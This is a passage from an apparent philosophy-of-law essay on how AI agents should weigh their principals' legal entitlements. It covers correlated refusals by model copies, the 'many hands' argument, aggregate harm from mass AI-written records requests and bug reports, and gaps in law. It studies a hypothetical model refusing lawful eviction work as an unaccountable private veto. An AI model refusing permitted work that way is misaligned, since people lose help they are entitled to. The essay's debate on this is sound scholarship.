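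Neither objection shows that the role of lawyer excuses what a lawyer does in it. Luban (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, borrows an analogy from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. A baseball player who hits a home run through a neighbour's window has to pay for the window, although the rules of baseball don't mention windows. He would escape paying only if he were playing "acidball", an imaginary game with an extra rule that dissolves all his other obligations. Similarly, a company that sells an AI agent is still responsible for the harm the agent does, even if the company describes the agent's role as loyal service.

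AI also strengthens Pepper's position. In 1986 he had to answer critics who pointed out that many people could not afford the lawyers his argument relied on. An agent that costs almost nothing could give those people the access he wanted everyone to have, and they would lose the most if it refused to help.

### Many copies with one disposition

The exchange between Pepper and Luban took place in a profession whose members disagree with each other. If half of all lawyers would refuse to write the Vietnam will, the client will have to ask an average of two. If nine in ten would refuse, she will have to ask an average of ten, and may give up. When many people decide separately whether to help, a project therefore gets harder as more of them disapprove, but it seldom becomes impossible.

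Copies of one AI model share a disposition, so a second copy is less likely than a second lawyer to give a different answer. The table compares copies with people in two simple cases. It assumes that people decide independently, and that a model is as likely to be disposed to refuse as one person is to refuse.

| Situation | Separate people | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| A client needs one helper out of 20, and each has a 90% chance of refusing | 12% chance that all refuse | 90% chance that all refuse |
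| A scheme needs 1,000 participants, and each has a 1% chance of refusing | 99.996% chance that someone refuses | 1% chance that any refuse |

An unpopular client is thus far more likely to find no help when the possible helpers are all copies of one model. Pepper argues in his rejoinder that people have full access to the rights in a bill of rights only through lawyers who don't screen, and these are often the rights of people whom most others dislike. In the scheme with 1,000 participants, using copies of one model puts the public at risk instead, because the organiser no longer has to recruit 1,000 people who might each refuse on grounds of conscience.

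Askell and colleagues write in Claude's constitution that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and could fail if enough of them refused. AI could remove this check by doing the work of those whose cooperation was needed. The constitution therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

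This is Luban's argument applied to political power, and it is more convincing there than in the case of the will. A would-be dictator may control the legislature and the courts, so an agent that asked only whether an order was lawful might help him. But one model's refusal is a weaker check than a civil service's refusal. A ruler could not retrain a whole civil service overnight, but whoever controls a model's training can change every copy at once, and the ruler could also switch to a different model.

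The figures in the table exaggerate the contrast. Soldiers and officials influence each other and fear the same superiors, and large numbers of them have often gone along with atrocities. A model's answers also vary with chance and wording, so a persistent user may eventually find a phrasing that works. But people who rephrase a request until a model agrees don't necessarily have the best reasons for it, so this variation is a bad substitute for disagreement between lawyers.

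### The objection that refusal is a private veto

France bans most evictions in winter. Suppose another country's legislature has debated such a ban and rejected it. Suppose also that most of that country's landlords use one company's model, which then declines to prepare eviction papers between November and March. No voter chose this policy and no court can review it, yet it could have much the same effect as the ban the legislature rejected. Pepper worried about an oligarchy of lawyers, but here a single company sets the policy. The model treats every landlord alike, which answers his complaint about arbitrary screening, but that uniformity makes the company's view harder to escape.

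Wendel's case for legal entitlements counts against the company here, because the refusal reopens a dispute that a fair procedure had settled. He also observes in *Lawyers as Quasi-Public Actors* that American lawyers have some public duties, such as helping people who can't pay. A company that controls most people's access to legal help has at least as strong a reason to accept such duties.

Defenders of refusal can reply that a landlord still has the right to evict and can fill in the forms himself, hire a lawyer or use another company's agent, so refusal leaves him where he was before agents existed. This reply is fair while those alternatives remain good, but it becomes weaker if lawyers become scarce, if rival companies adopt similar policies, or if the tenant has an agent and the landlord does not.

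A better reply is that a company can't avoid making a policy for everyone. If its model prepares every lawful eviction on request, the company removes the hesitation of all the clerks, agents and lawyers who might have suggested waiting another month. The landlord can switch to another company's model, but the tenant has no say in which one the landlord uses. *Misplaced Fidelity*, Luban's review of Wendel's book, argues that lawyers owe loyalty to other members of the community and not to legal norms as such, and the tenant is one of those members.

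This reply doesn't justify the winter policy, since the legislature had considered winter evictions and allowed them. It works better for permissions that lawmakers didn't restrict because they could expect most people not to use them, or not to help others use them. It works best when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, as with a seizure of power, because a mistaken refusal then does much less harm than a mistaken agreement repeated by every copy of an AI agent.

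For an ordinary eviction, Pepper's moral dialogue seems the better model. Under the constitution, Claude may similarly voice concerns about decisions within a user's own purview but should respect the user's wishes. An agent could tell the landlord that the tenant has paid on time for six years and offer to draft a repayment plan, then prepare the eviction papers if she still wants them. The tenant would keep some of the protection that a hesitant clerk once gave him, and the landlord would still make the decision.

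## When lawful acts add up to a harm

An eviction is serious enough for an agent to check with the landlord first. Agents will spend much more of their time on acts that hardly seem worth asking about, such as requesting a document from a council, objecting to a neighbour's extension or reporting a bug in a program. Many such acts can together cause harm, called aggregate harm, even though each one is lawful and nearly harmless by itself.

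The entitlement boundary applies to one act at a time, so it doesn't prevent aggregate harm. If a principal has a right to send the first request to a records office, they usually have a right to send the thousandth. Comparing the agent to a person doesn't help much either. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could design AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human, but those rules usually don't limit the number of requests.

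### Repetition, parallel use and escalation

Aggregate harm can arise through repetition, parallel use or escalation, and the blame falls differently in each case.

In repetition, one principal uses a right thousands of times. The principal chose the total, or chose to run an agent without a limit, and can usually find out how much it burdens other people. A neighbour who plays the trumpet for one minute does no harm, but if he plays for one minute in every five all night, he can't defend himself by saying that each minute is harmless. Heavy use can be justified, as when a newspaper needs thousands of records to expose a corrupt police force. It is wrong when the burden on others far exceeds the benefit, or when the principal could get the same benefit while burdening them much less.

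In parallel use, thousands of principals each use a right once, through the same model. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what her council spent on new bins. The chatbot can't find the answer and offers to draft a formal request for the information, which she sends. She has done nothing wrong, and she doesn't know that thousands of other people received the same suggestion that week. The developer can much more easily notice the pattern and change it, for example by making the model search for published figures first. A developer that expects too many requests for councils to handle and does nothing deserves some blame. But if the requests are worth answering, the fault may lie with a legislature that created the right and never paid for enough staff.

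In escalation, agents react to one another, so that each lawful act prompts more. Suppose that each letter in a dispute leads on average to r further letters. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first letter, is

1 / (1 − r)

If r is the chance that a letter gets a reply, one letter leads to an average total of two letters when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. When people write the letters, r tends to fall because somebody gets tired or decides that the matter isn't worth more time. If both sides tell their agents to answer every letter, r is 1 and the exchange never ends.

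Two booksellers' pricing programs got into a loop of this kind in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one Amazon seller priced a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the higher one passed $23 million before anybody stepped in. Both sellers were entitled to set their own prices, and neither wanted this result. The loop did little harm because nobody had to buy the book, but a person who receives a legal demand usually has to respond. The people who set up such agents are at fault mainly for not giving them a stopping point, especially once they have seen what happens without one.

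### A records office and ten residents

Suppose a town's records office has 3,000 staff hours a year and spends 3 hours on each request. It can answer 1,000 requests a year, and it receives 800. Ten residents then set up agents that each file one lawful request a day, adding 3,650 requests a year. The office now receives 4,450 requests a year but can still answer only 1,000, so its backlog grows by 3,450 a year.

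The table shows roughly who gets the answers if the office deals with requests in the order they arrive.

| Residents filing daily | Requests a year | Answers to daily filers | Answers to everyone else | Yearly growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| One | 1,165 | 313 | 687 | 165 |
| Ten | 4,450 | 820 | 180 | 3,450 |

One filer sending a request every day is enough to overload the office, which had room for only 200 more requests a year. With ten such filers, the rest of the town gets a total of 180 answers a year instead of 800.

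The office answers more requests than before, since its staff no longer have spare time. The main loss is delay. Someone who files at the end of the first year has 3,450 requests ahead of theirs and will wait almost three and a half years. The wait for a new request passes one year after only about three and a half months. If a record is useless to the requester after a year, as a building inspection report might be to a tenant with a court date, the office will soon spend all 3,000 hours on answers that come too late. The delay also affects the ten residents, because their urgent requests join the same queue.

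To keep up, the office would need 13,350 staff hours a year, almost four and a half times what it has. Alternatively, it could use AI to cut the time per request from 3 hours to 40 minutes. That might work for finding documents, but somebody still has to check them for private information before release.

If 3,650 residents each filed one request a year instead, the backlog would grow just as fast. In the original case, the office could protect other people by answering one request from each person in turn. That would not help here, because each resident has only one request, and it would be hard to call any of them unreasonable.

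### Requests for public records

Public bodies must keep answering freedom of information requests even when they receive very many, because each requester has a claim-right to a response, however many other people have asked. Miller (2026) reports in *Freedom of Information in the news* that, in the week to 4 December 2026, a British council faced enforcement action from the Information Commissioner, the freedom of information regulator, after neglecting its backlog. Another public body received a reprimand for "suspending" one person's right to make requests.

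The largest American figures are for repeated requests for public records. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes companies that collect government records and use AI to turn them into sales leads for firms that want to sell to public agencies. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year. NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that rate it would send over 3.6 million a year, more than twice the record 1.7 million that the whole federal government received last year.

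These companies spread their requests over thousands of agencies, so each office sees only a small part of the total. Panton, a Vermont town of 660 people, used to get about one request a year from SmartProcure. It now gets one a quarter, along with more specific requests from other companies at least monthly. The town clerk, Kyle Rowe, who also handles budgets, vendor payments and tax disputes, compared answering the requests to unpaid opposition research on taxpayers' time. Four requests a year from one company would not look excessive to a court. But if each of the 360,000 requests that SmartProcure and Pursuit send a year took a clerk one hour, answering them would take 360,000 hours of public employees' time.

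The companies' work may make public purchasing somewhat more competitive, which would benefit taxpayers, but the towns pay for the search while the companies and their customers get the sales leads. The companies also know how many requests they send, so unlike the woman asking about bins, they can't claim not to know the total.

There is some evidence of parallel use in Britain. In May, Miller reported a poll by the Information Commissioner's Office in which about 12 per cent of people said they had made a freedom of information request because a generative AI prompted them to. That would be more than six million British adults, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have counted any question they sent to a public body. But even a much smaller share would matter, because it would mean chatbots are suggesting requests to people who had not planned to make one. Miller suggests publishing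 more information might help, since a chatbot would be less likely to suggest a request if it could find the answer.

The regulator's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (ICO, 2026) advises public bodies that they must respond to a request written with AI if it meets the usual legal requirements. It also reports staff complaints that AI-written requests tend to be longer, broader and harder to understand. People may then use AI to write long replies when the office asks for clarification. AI use can therefore increase both the number of requests and the hours each one takes. In the example above, if the average rose from 3 hours to 4, the office could answer only 750 requests a year, fewer than the 800 it received before anyone had an agent.

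It is uncertain how much of the strain comes from AI. Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 937 requests last year, up from 581 in 2021, but that rise began before ChatGPT came out. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals* warns that the rise is putting enforcement at risk, but slower public bodies could cause such a rise as easily as chatbots could. The US federal government has also been cutting the staff who answer requests. According to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), full-time staff at the main agencies fell 16 per cent in a year, while backlogs rose 27 per cent.

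The Department of Education has received more AI-written freedom of information requests and lost staff who handle them. According to Newsroom America, David Cuillier of the University of Florida concluded that AI had wholly or partly written at least 29 per cent of the requests the department received in July, up from almost none before 2025. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) states that the department had lost 54 per cent of its freedom of information staff. Losing half the staff would create a backlog in most offices even if requests did not increase, and some of the people who used AI would have filed requests without it.

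The committee surveyed 193 current and recent federal freedom of information staff between January and March 2026. Two-thirds were moderately or extremely concerned about the volume of requests. But when asked which requests were hardest to handle, respondents most often named particular kinds of record, especially emails. Mass requests, including those submitted through AI or other automation, came last of the seven main answers. For federal staff, at least, a few very broad requests seem to cause more trouble than many small ones. One respondent pointed out that computers can now find electronic records much faster than people can review and release them, which nobody could have foreseen when the law took effect in 1967.

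### Reports of software flaws

Reports of security flaws are a harder case, because many of them are useful to the people they overwhelm. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software the internet depends on. Anyone may look for flaws in it and tell the maintainers, who usually have no legal duty to reply.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find and fix flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers.

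Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 fixes for 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have therefore fixed 4 or 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported, depending on the count. Both companies have an interest in the result, since VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

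Timing explains part of the gap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November and marked only 15 more as fixed. But Anthropic has not yet told maintainers about most of its findings, so maintainers can hardly be blamed for leaving those unfixed, and they may still fix the ones reported recently. Duplicates in the ledger also rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. Garrity thinks this is because findings wait so long that someone else discovers the same flaw first. This is a drawback of parallel use, because a second report of a flaw adds little and somebody still has to compare it with the first.

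Daniel Stenberg gives the best account from the receiving side. He is the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has perhaps thirty billion installations. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him saying that security reports were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. In October, Stenberg spent most of a week on reports arriving at about ten a day.

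Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months all involved AI to some extent, and that most were accurate, though far too long. Reports of invented flaws had been a nuisance in earlier years but had practically disappeared since the spring. He rejects the advice to ignore the reports. No law obliges the project to fix anything, but ignoring them would make its users less safe and harm its reputation, and some of its developers have contracts to supply secure versions. The maintainers are therefore legally free to refuse, unlike a British council, but in practice they have little freedom to do so.

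In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports in one email, at the project's request. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 as security flaws, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and in the remaining report, the recommended change would have created the flaw it described. That left the maintainers with 41 real problems to deal with, and 11 were still waiting almost two weeks later. Most were problems that no user had ever run into. Fixing them still improves curl a little, but Stenberg is considering whether to leave the scheme if the findings remain so trivial.

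The flood of reports has already put curl's users at slightly more risk. Since 26 October, the project has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw before a fix is out. He also describes how publishing fixes leads to more reports. As soon as curl announces a set of flaws and their fixes, researchers run the announcement through their own AI models to look for similar mistakes, and send in the results.

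Programmers' custom of answering vulnerability reports promptly also depended on those reports being scarce. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls teaching new members of a security team that they could ignore any other feedback but had to promptly answer anyone who reported a flaw in private. The reporter was giving them a rare insight and time to fix the flaw before attackers learned of it. Now maintainers and attackers can both get similar results from a model, so Valsorda doubts that reports still deserve special treatment. This seems right for a report that contains only a model's output, but it would be a pity if maintainers came to ignore a researcher who has spent a week confirming a serious flaw.

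Whoever reports flaws can do much of the checking that would otherwise fall to maintainers. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy also rules out sending large volumes of findings to one project without contacting it first, and eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. But if it does, a serious flaw may stay unreported while attackers use their own models to look for it.

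### Objections, personal data and comments on rules

British public bodies also report receiving more complaints and letters. *The Guardian* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of the Guardian's November reporting, quotes caseworker Holly Wickens as saying that AI plays a part in half of the emails her office receives. Researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and GovAI use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI requests overwhelm public bodies.

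Objecting to a neighbour's building plans used to take an evening or more of reading and writing. In 2025 a British service called Objector began offering to find grounds for an objection and write it for 45 pounds. Many English councils have had rules that send an application to a committee of councillors once it attracts a certain number of objections, even though planning officers are supposed to weigh the grounds and not the number of letters. The number of objections was a reasonable sign of strong local feeling when each letter took an evening. If agents can produce the letters in minutes, minor applications will reach the committee too, and people with larger projects will wait longer for a decision.

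European and British data protection law lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, usually free and within a month. An organisation may refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because the same person keeps repeating them. Suppose an agent sends one request to each of the 300 companies that appear in its principal's inbox. The principal has made 300 requests, but each company has received only one and has no grounds for calling it repetitive. If 10,000 customers of one company use agents this way, that company gets 10,000 requests, each from a person who has asked it only once.

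Even without modern AI, people have flooded American regulators with comments on proposed rules. Federal agencies must generally invite the public to comment on a new rule and must respond to significant points, or a court may strike the rule down. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One 19-year-old student had submitted over 7.7 million under invented names.

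An agent that kept to its principal's entitlements would not invent names, so most of that episode lies outside the entitlement boundary. But it could still help a million real people comment, each in different words. An agency can answer a million copies of one form letter with one paragraph, but when the wording varies, staff have to read the comments, or trust software to sort them, before they know that most make the same point. They may then overlook a comment from a small manufacturer that has spotted a real technical error in the rule.

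### Parfit's argument about imperceptible effects

Someone who sends one more request or comment can truthfully say that nobody will notice the difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this is not always a good excuse. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom used to turn up the current on one victim's machine in a thousand tiny steps. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step. Every victim suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

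The torturers clearly still act wrongly, and since they all do the same thing for the same reasons, it would be odd to blame only some of them. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone. In his view, each person acts wrongly if they know that the acts together cause suffering and believe that enough other people will act the same way.

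Another of Parfit's examples fits people who request records better than the torturers do, because these people want something worth having. Many fishermen share a lake. Each can catch more by fishing without limit, but doing so reduces the others' total catch by more than he gains. The loss is spread over so many people that none of them notices what any one fisherman has taken.

Shelly Kagan objected in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that Parfit's sets of acts are unnecessary. The victim feels nothing at the start and is in agony after a thousand button presses. Kagan argues that this could not happen if no single press changed how the victim felt, so at least one press must make a noticeable difference. In his view, the risk of making that press is enough to make each torturer's act wrong. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that there may be no such press, just as there is no single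 grain whose removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

The records office example doesn't depend on who is right, because the effect of one request is easy to calculate. In the version where 3,650 residents each file once, the office spends about a thousandth of a year on each request. If the first person in a queue of 3,451 withdraws, everyone else gets an answer almost nine hours sooner. Nobody who has been waiting for years would notice the difference, but across 3,450 people it adds up to almost three and a half years of waiting. Delaying others that much may still be justified for a request that matters a good deal to the person who makes it, but probably not for one that an agent files daily just in case something turns up.

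The calculation also applies when a company argues that the office was in trouble anyway. Parfit describes a morning when only one torturer comes to work and finds the victims already in severe pain from natural causes. Pressing his button has the same effect as on any other day. Similarly, if an office has a long queue because the government dismissed half its staff, a company's thousand extra requests delay people just as much as if other companies had created the queue. The company still chose to add to the wait, even though the government is responsible for the cuts.

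Parfit's argument is hardly needed for repetition. A company that sends 180,000 requests a year is responsible for all of them, so it can't assess the harm of each one separately. Its agent can also count the requests. Before filing the 365th request of the year, an agent could combine the remaining questions into one letter or check whether the office has already published the answers.

Escalation fits Parfit's examples less well, because his torturers don't respond to each other. If a letter provokes nine more, its effects include those nine and are no longer small. A principal who knows the other side's agent answers everything should count the likely replies among the effects of writing. The same goes for the other side, so neither can excuse a tenth letter by saying it only answered the ninth.

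Parfit's argument matters most for parallel use, where it usually implies that the users aren't at fault. The woman who asked about the bins doesn't know that her request is one of thousands, so she doesn't meet his condition about knowledge. The developer may well meet it, at least after public bodies have complained, because it can see or estimate how often its model suggests a formal request. But Parfit also insists that sets of acts can do good as well as harm. Thousands of minor fixes may make a program noticeably safer although no single one does, and thousands of records requests may make a council more careful with money. The developer therefore has to weigh the benefits of all the requests against the delay they cause. It can often reduce the delay without turning anyone away, by having the model look for published answers, keep each request short and ask only for what the user needs.

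## Conduct that no law yet addresses

Suppose a town lets anyone reserve its tennis courts online for free. A resident tells her AI agent to reserve every court for the summer and sell the slots. The town has no limit on reservations and no rule against reselling them, because nobody has ever tried it. Nobody decided to allow this, whereas a legislature deliberately gave people the right to request public records, even if it expected fewer requests. The agent therefore has to work out whether the absence of a rule counts as permission.

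### Express and default permission

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). A person has weak permission to do something if no authority has forbidden it, and strong permission if, roughly, an authority has considered it and decided to allow it. The resident has strong permission to reserve a court, but only weak permission to sell the slot.

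Von Wright pointed out that new kinds of act appear as people's skills and institutions change. Lawmakers had no reason to consider drunkenness, for example, before somebody discovered how to make alcohol. So there are always some acts that an authority has not yet considered.

An express permission can also come with protection. The authority may only promise to tolerate the act, or it may also forbid others to interfere or order them to help. A default permission includes none of this. In Hohfeld's terms it is a bare liberty, so the resident has no legal complaint if the town cancels her reservations.

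An English case from 1979 shows how much a default permission can cover. James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned that the police had listened to his telephone calls. No statute allowed or forbade police telephone tapping, and nobody had trespassed on his property because the tapping took place at the exchange. Sir Robert Megarry ruled that the tapping was lawful because people in England may do anything that the law does not forbid. He added that telephone tapping clearly needed legislation. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights held that the tapping had violated Malone's right to privacy because English law did not make clear when officials could do it. Parliament passed a statute on tapping the next year.

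Many legal systems now require officials, but not private people, to have legal authority for what they do. An agent working for a tax office can therefore rely less on default permissions than one working for a shopper.

### Do laws have gaps?

The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued in *Normative Systems* (1971) that the principle that people may do whatever no law forbids does little to settle new cases. If "may" means only that no law forbids the act (weak permission), the principle is a tautology, true even in a country without laws. If "may" means that somebody has authorised the act (strong permission), the principle is usually false. It becomes true only where a legal system adopts a rule authorising whatever it does not forbid. Most criminal law has such a rule, since courts may not punish people for something that was not a crime when they did it.

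Alchourrón and Bulygin illustrated a gap in the law with Argentina's rules on transferring land that belongs to someone else. Whether the owner can recover the land may depend on whether the person who transferred it acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient paid. These conditions produce eight possible cases, and the rules Alchourrón and Bulygin examined did not settle some of them. In those cases, the lack of a rule could equally be used to argue that the recipient may keep the land, since no rule requires its return, or that the owner may have it back, since no rule has ended the ownership.

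Joseph Raz disagreed in *Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps* (1979). He held that if the law contains no reason against an act, the law permits it, so there is no gap. In his view, real gaps arise where legal language is vague or where rules conflict. Bulygin later replied that Raz was again using the weak sense of permission.

Both sides agree that nobody has forbidden the resale of the tennis slots or decided to allow it, and these facts matter most to an agent. They disagree about whether to call this a gap. Raz's account is still useful in practice, because an agent will probably encounter vague or conflicting rules more often than no rules at all.

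### Does the absence of a rule create an entitlement?

Wendel defers to legal entitlements because a fair procedure has settled a disagreement. When lawmakers have never considered an act, no procedure has settled anything, so on Wendel's reasoning a default permission does not deserve the same deference. For example, the town has never decided whether court slots may be resold, so someone who objects to their resale is not reopening a settled question.

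But lawmakers sometimes leave conduct alone on purpose. If the town council had debated a ban on resale and rejected it, its decision would deserve about as much respect as a written permission. If most councillors had wanted a limit but could not agree on the number, the absence of a rule would show only that they disagreed. An agent can often learn what happened from minutes, committee reports and failed proposals.

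A failed proposal is weak evidence, however, that legislators deliberately chose to allow what it would have banned, because most proposals fail for lack of time or support and never get a proper debate. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* cites a count of more than 150 federal bills about AI in one two-year Congress.

A defender of default permission could reply that free societies have adopted a general rule that people may try something new without asking, and that anyone who wants a prohibition has to persuade a legislature. This rule is valuable, and it is a good reason not to punish the resident for selling her slots. But it only determines who has to do the persuading, and doesn't show that the new conduct is fair to the people it affects. The resident's agent therefore can't cite it as a reason to ignore the other people who wanted to play tennis.

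### Why the law is late

The philosopher James Moor gave an early account of the problem in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Computers can carry out almost any activity that people can break down into inputs, outputs and logical steps, so they keep giving people new choices. Often no policy covers these choices, or only a poor one does, which Moor called a "policy vacuum". He added that confusion about concepts often contributes to these vacuums. Before lawmakers could decide who may copy a computer program, for example, they had to decide whether a program is more like a text, an invention or an idea.

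People can easily overestimate how much conduct no law addresses. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that technological change causes four kinds of legal problem.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| New conduct may need a new rule | Software that buys concert tickets faster than fans can, which Congress restricted in 2016 |
| Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | Whether an AI agent's maker "accesses" the websites where the agent shops |
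| An existing rule covers too much or too little | Illinois's damages for each unlawful fingerprint scan |
| An existing rule has lost its justification | Rules that send a building application to a committee once enough people have written to object |

Only the first problem involves a true default permission. In the other three, lawmakers made a decision, and an agent can consider what they decided and why.

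Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law. "A-legality" is the philosopher Hans Lindahl's term for conduct that existing law can't classify as legal or illegal. In Veitch's first example, a company copies the internet to train a model. The company and copyright holders disagree about whether this is lawful, but both accept that legal rules apply. Veitch argues that applying legal norms to the trained model's own decisions, by contrast, would be a category mistake, because a model is not a legal person and sanctions don't motivate it.

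An AI model is not a legal person and doesn't worry about damages, but the people who make and use it are legal persons and do. The law can hold a guard dog's owner responsible when the dog bites someone, and courts can treat an AI agent's user or maker in the same way. Veitch's argument is more convincing for agents that hold their own funds on a blockchain and have no identifiable operator, because a court may then find nobody to hold responsible.

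### The case for waiting

Delay by lawmakers can be useful because it lets people experiment without a licence and learn which fears were justified. Dickinson defends waiting on these grounds and argues that legislatures tend to follow a cycle of wonder, fear and regulation. The Catholic Church, for instance, first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared that it would undermine the Church's authority.

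Dickinson gives several reasons why early laws turn out badly. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and they can't collect the detailed local knowledge a good rule needs. Large companies have the most to gain from influencing the rules, so they often help write them. Small companies may be unable to comply. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, while its larger competitors could afford the checks. Agencies also find bad rules hard to correct, because the procedures for changing them have become slow and open to legal challenge.

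Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 fits this account well. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not free light cars from these rules until 1896.

Other early laws have worked much better. In 1990 Britain banned researchers from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Nobody came close to that limit until 2016, about a quarter of a century after Parliament set it. Many of Dickinson's historical examples concern novels, comics, films, radio and video games, where people mainly feared the effect on morals. Those examples are a weaker guide to conduct that measurably harms other people, such as taking all the tennis courts.

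Dickinson also argues that general law already covers much new conduct. Rules about fraud, negligence and contract aren't written for particular technologies, so courts can apply them to inventions that nobody foresaw. A Canadian tribunal did this in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable under the existing law of negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

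General duties therefore make default permissions narrower than they first appear. An agent that uses a new method to deceive somebody is still committing fraud for its principal, which the entitlement boundary forbids. Before concluding that no law applies, an agent should check these general duties as well as the rules written for its industry.

But these duties work best when one person suffers a definite loss and can show who caused it. Moffatt could point to a specific conversation and a specific fare. A resident who can't find an available tennis court has lost too little to sue over, and may have no legal claim anyway. Harm spread across many people is therefore the least likely to come before a judge, and the courts could take a very long time to deal with it.

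### Meeting a gap and searching for one

An agent may come across an unregulated act while doing something else, or it may choose an act because no rule prevents it. Suppose a man asks his agent to find him running shoes, and the best price is on a website where nobody knows whether agents may shop. He would want the shoes just as much if a statute expressly allowed agents to buy them. An investment fund might instead tell its agent to read every statute in the country and list profitable acts that no rule prevents.

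Using agents to search for gaps in the law changes which gaps people use as well as how many. Suppose one unregulated act in a hundred lets someone gain by harming others. An agent that comes across 50 unregulated acts a year in ordinary work will find a harmful one about once every two years. An agent that searches through 100,000 will find about a thousand. Harmful acts will probably also be overrepresented among the most profitable ones, because businesses have usually already taken the easy gains that hurt nobody. The absence of a rule is therefore weaker evidence that an act is harmless when an agent finds the act by searching than when the agent comes across it by chance.

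Kolt quotes Bruce Schneier's idea of an AI told to pursue "maximum profit legally". Schneier develops this worry in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), where he extends the word "hack" from computers to any system of rules. In his sense, a hack follows the rules but defeats their purpose and harms somebody else. Tax law is his main example, because accountants and lawyers already search it for loopholes much as hackers search software for bugs. He expects AI to find more loopholes and to find them faster.

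Schneier also sees a defensive use for this ability: a legislature could have an AI search a bill for loopholes before passing it. In the long run this may help lawmakers more than the people who exploit loopholes. But existing laws were not tested this way, and until somebody checks and repairs them, whoever searches them first has the advantage.

### Legal zero-days

In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, apply the idea to flaws that could disrupt a government or another part of society. They define a legal zero-day by five criteria:

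1. It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
2. It takes effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to fix.

The main example is Australia's dual citizenship crisis. The constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but other countries can pass their citizenship to people who never asked for it. In July 2017, Senator Scott Ludlam resigned after a barrister discovered that he was still a citizen of New Zealand. Other members, including the deputy prime minister, then found that they had the same problem. The deputy prime minister's departure threatened the government's majority. The disruption lasted about 18 months.

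The case doesn't fit the second criterion perfectly. Some senators resigned as soon as they checked their papers, but the deputy prime minister lost his seat only when the High Court ruled against him that October. Immediate effects may therefore be rarer than the definition suggests. Still, the crisis began when a barrister checked one senator's citizenship, and an agent could run similar checks on every member of every parliament.

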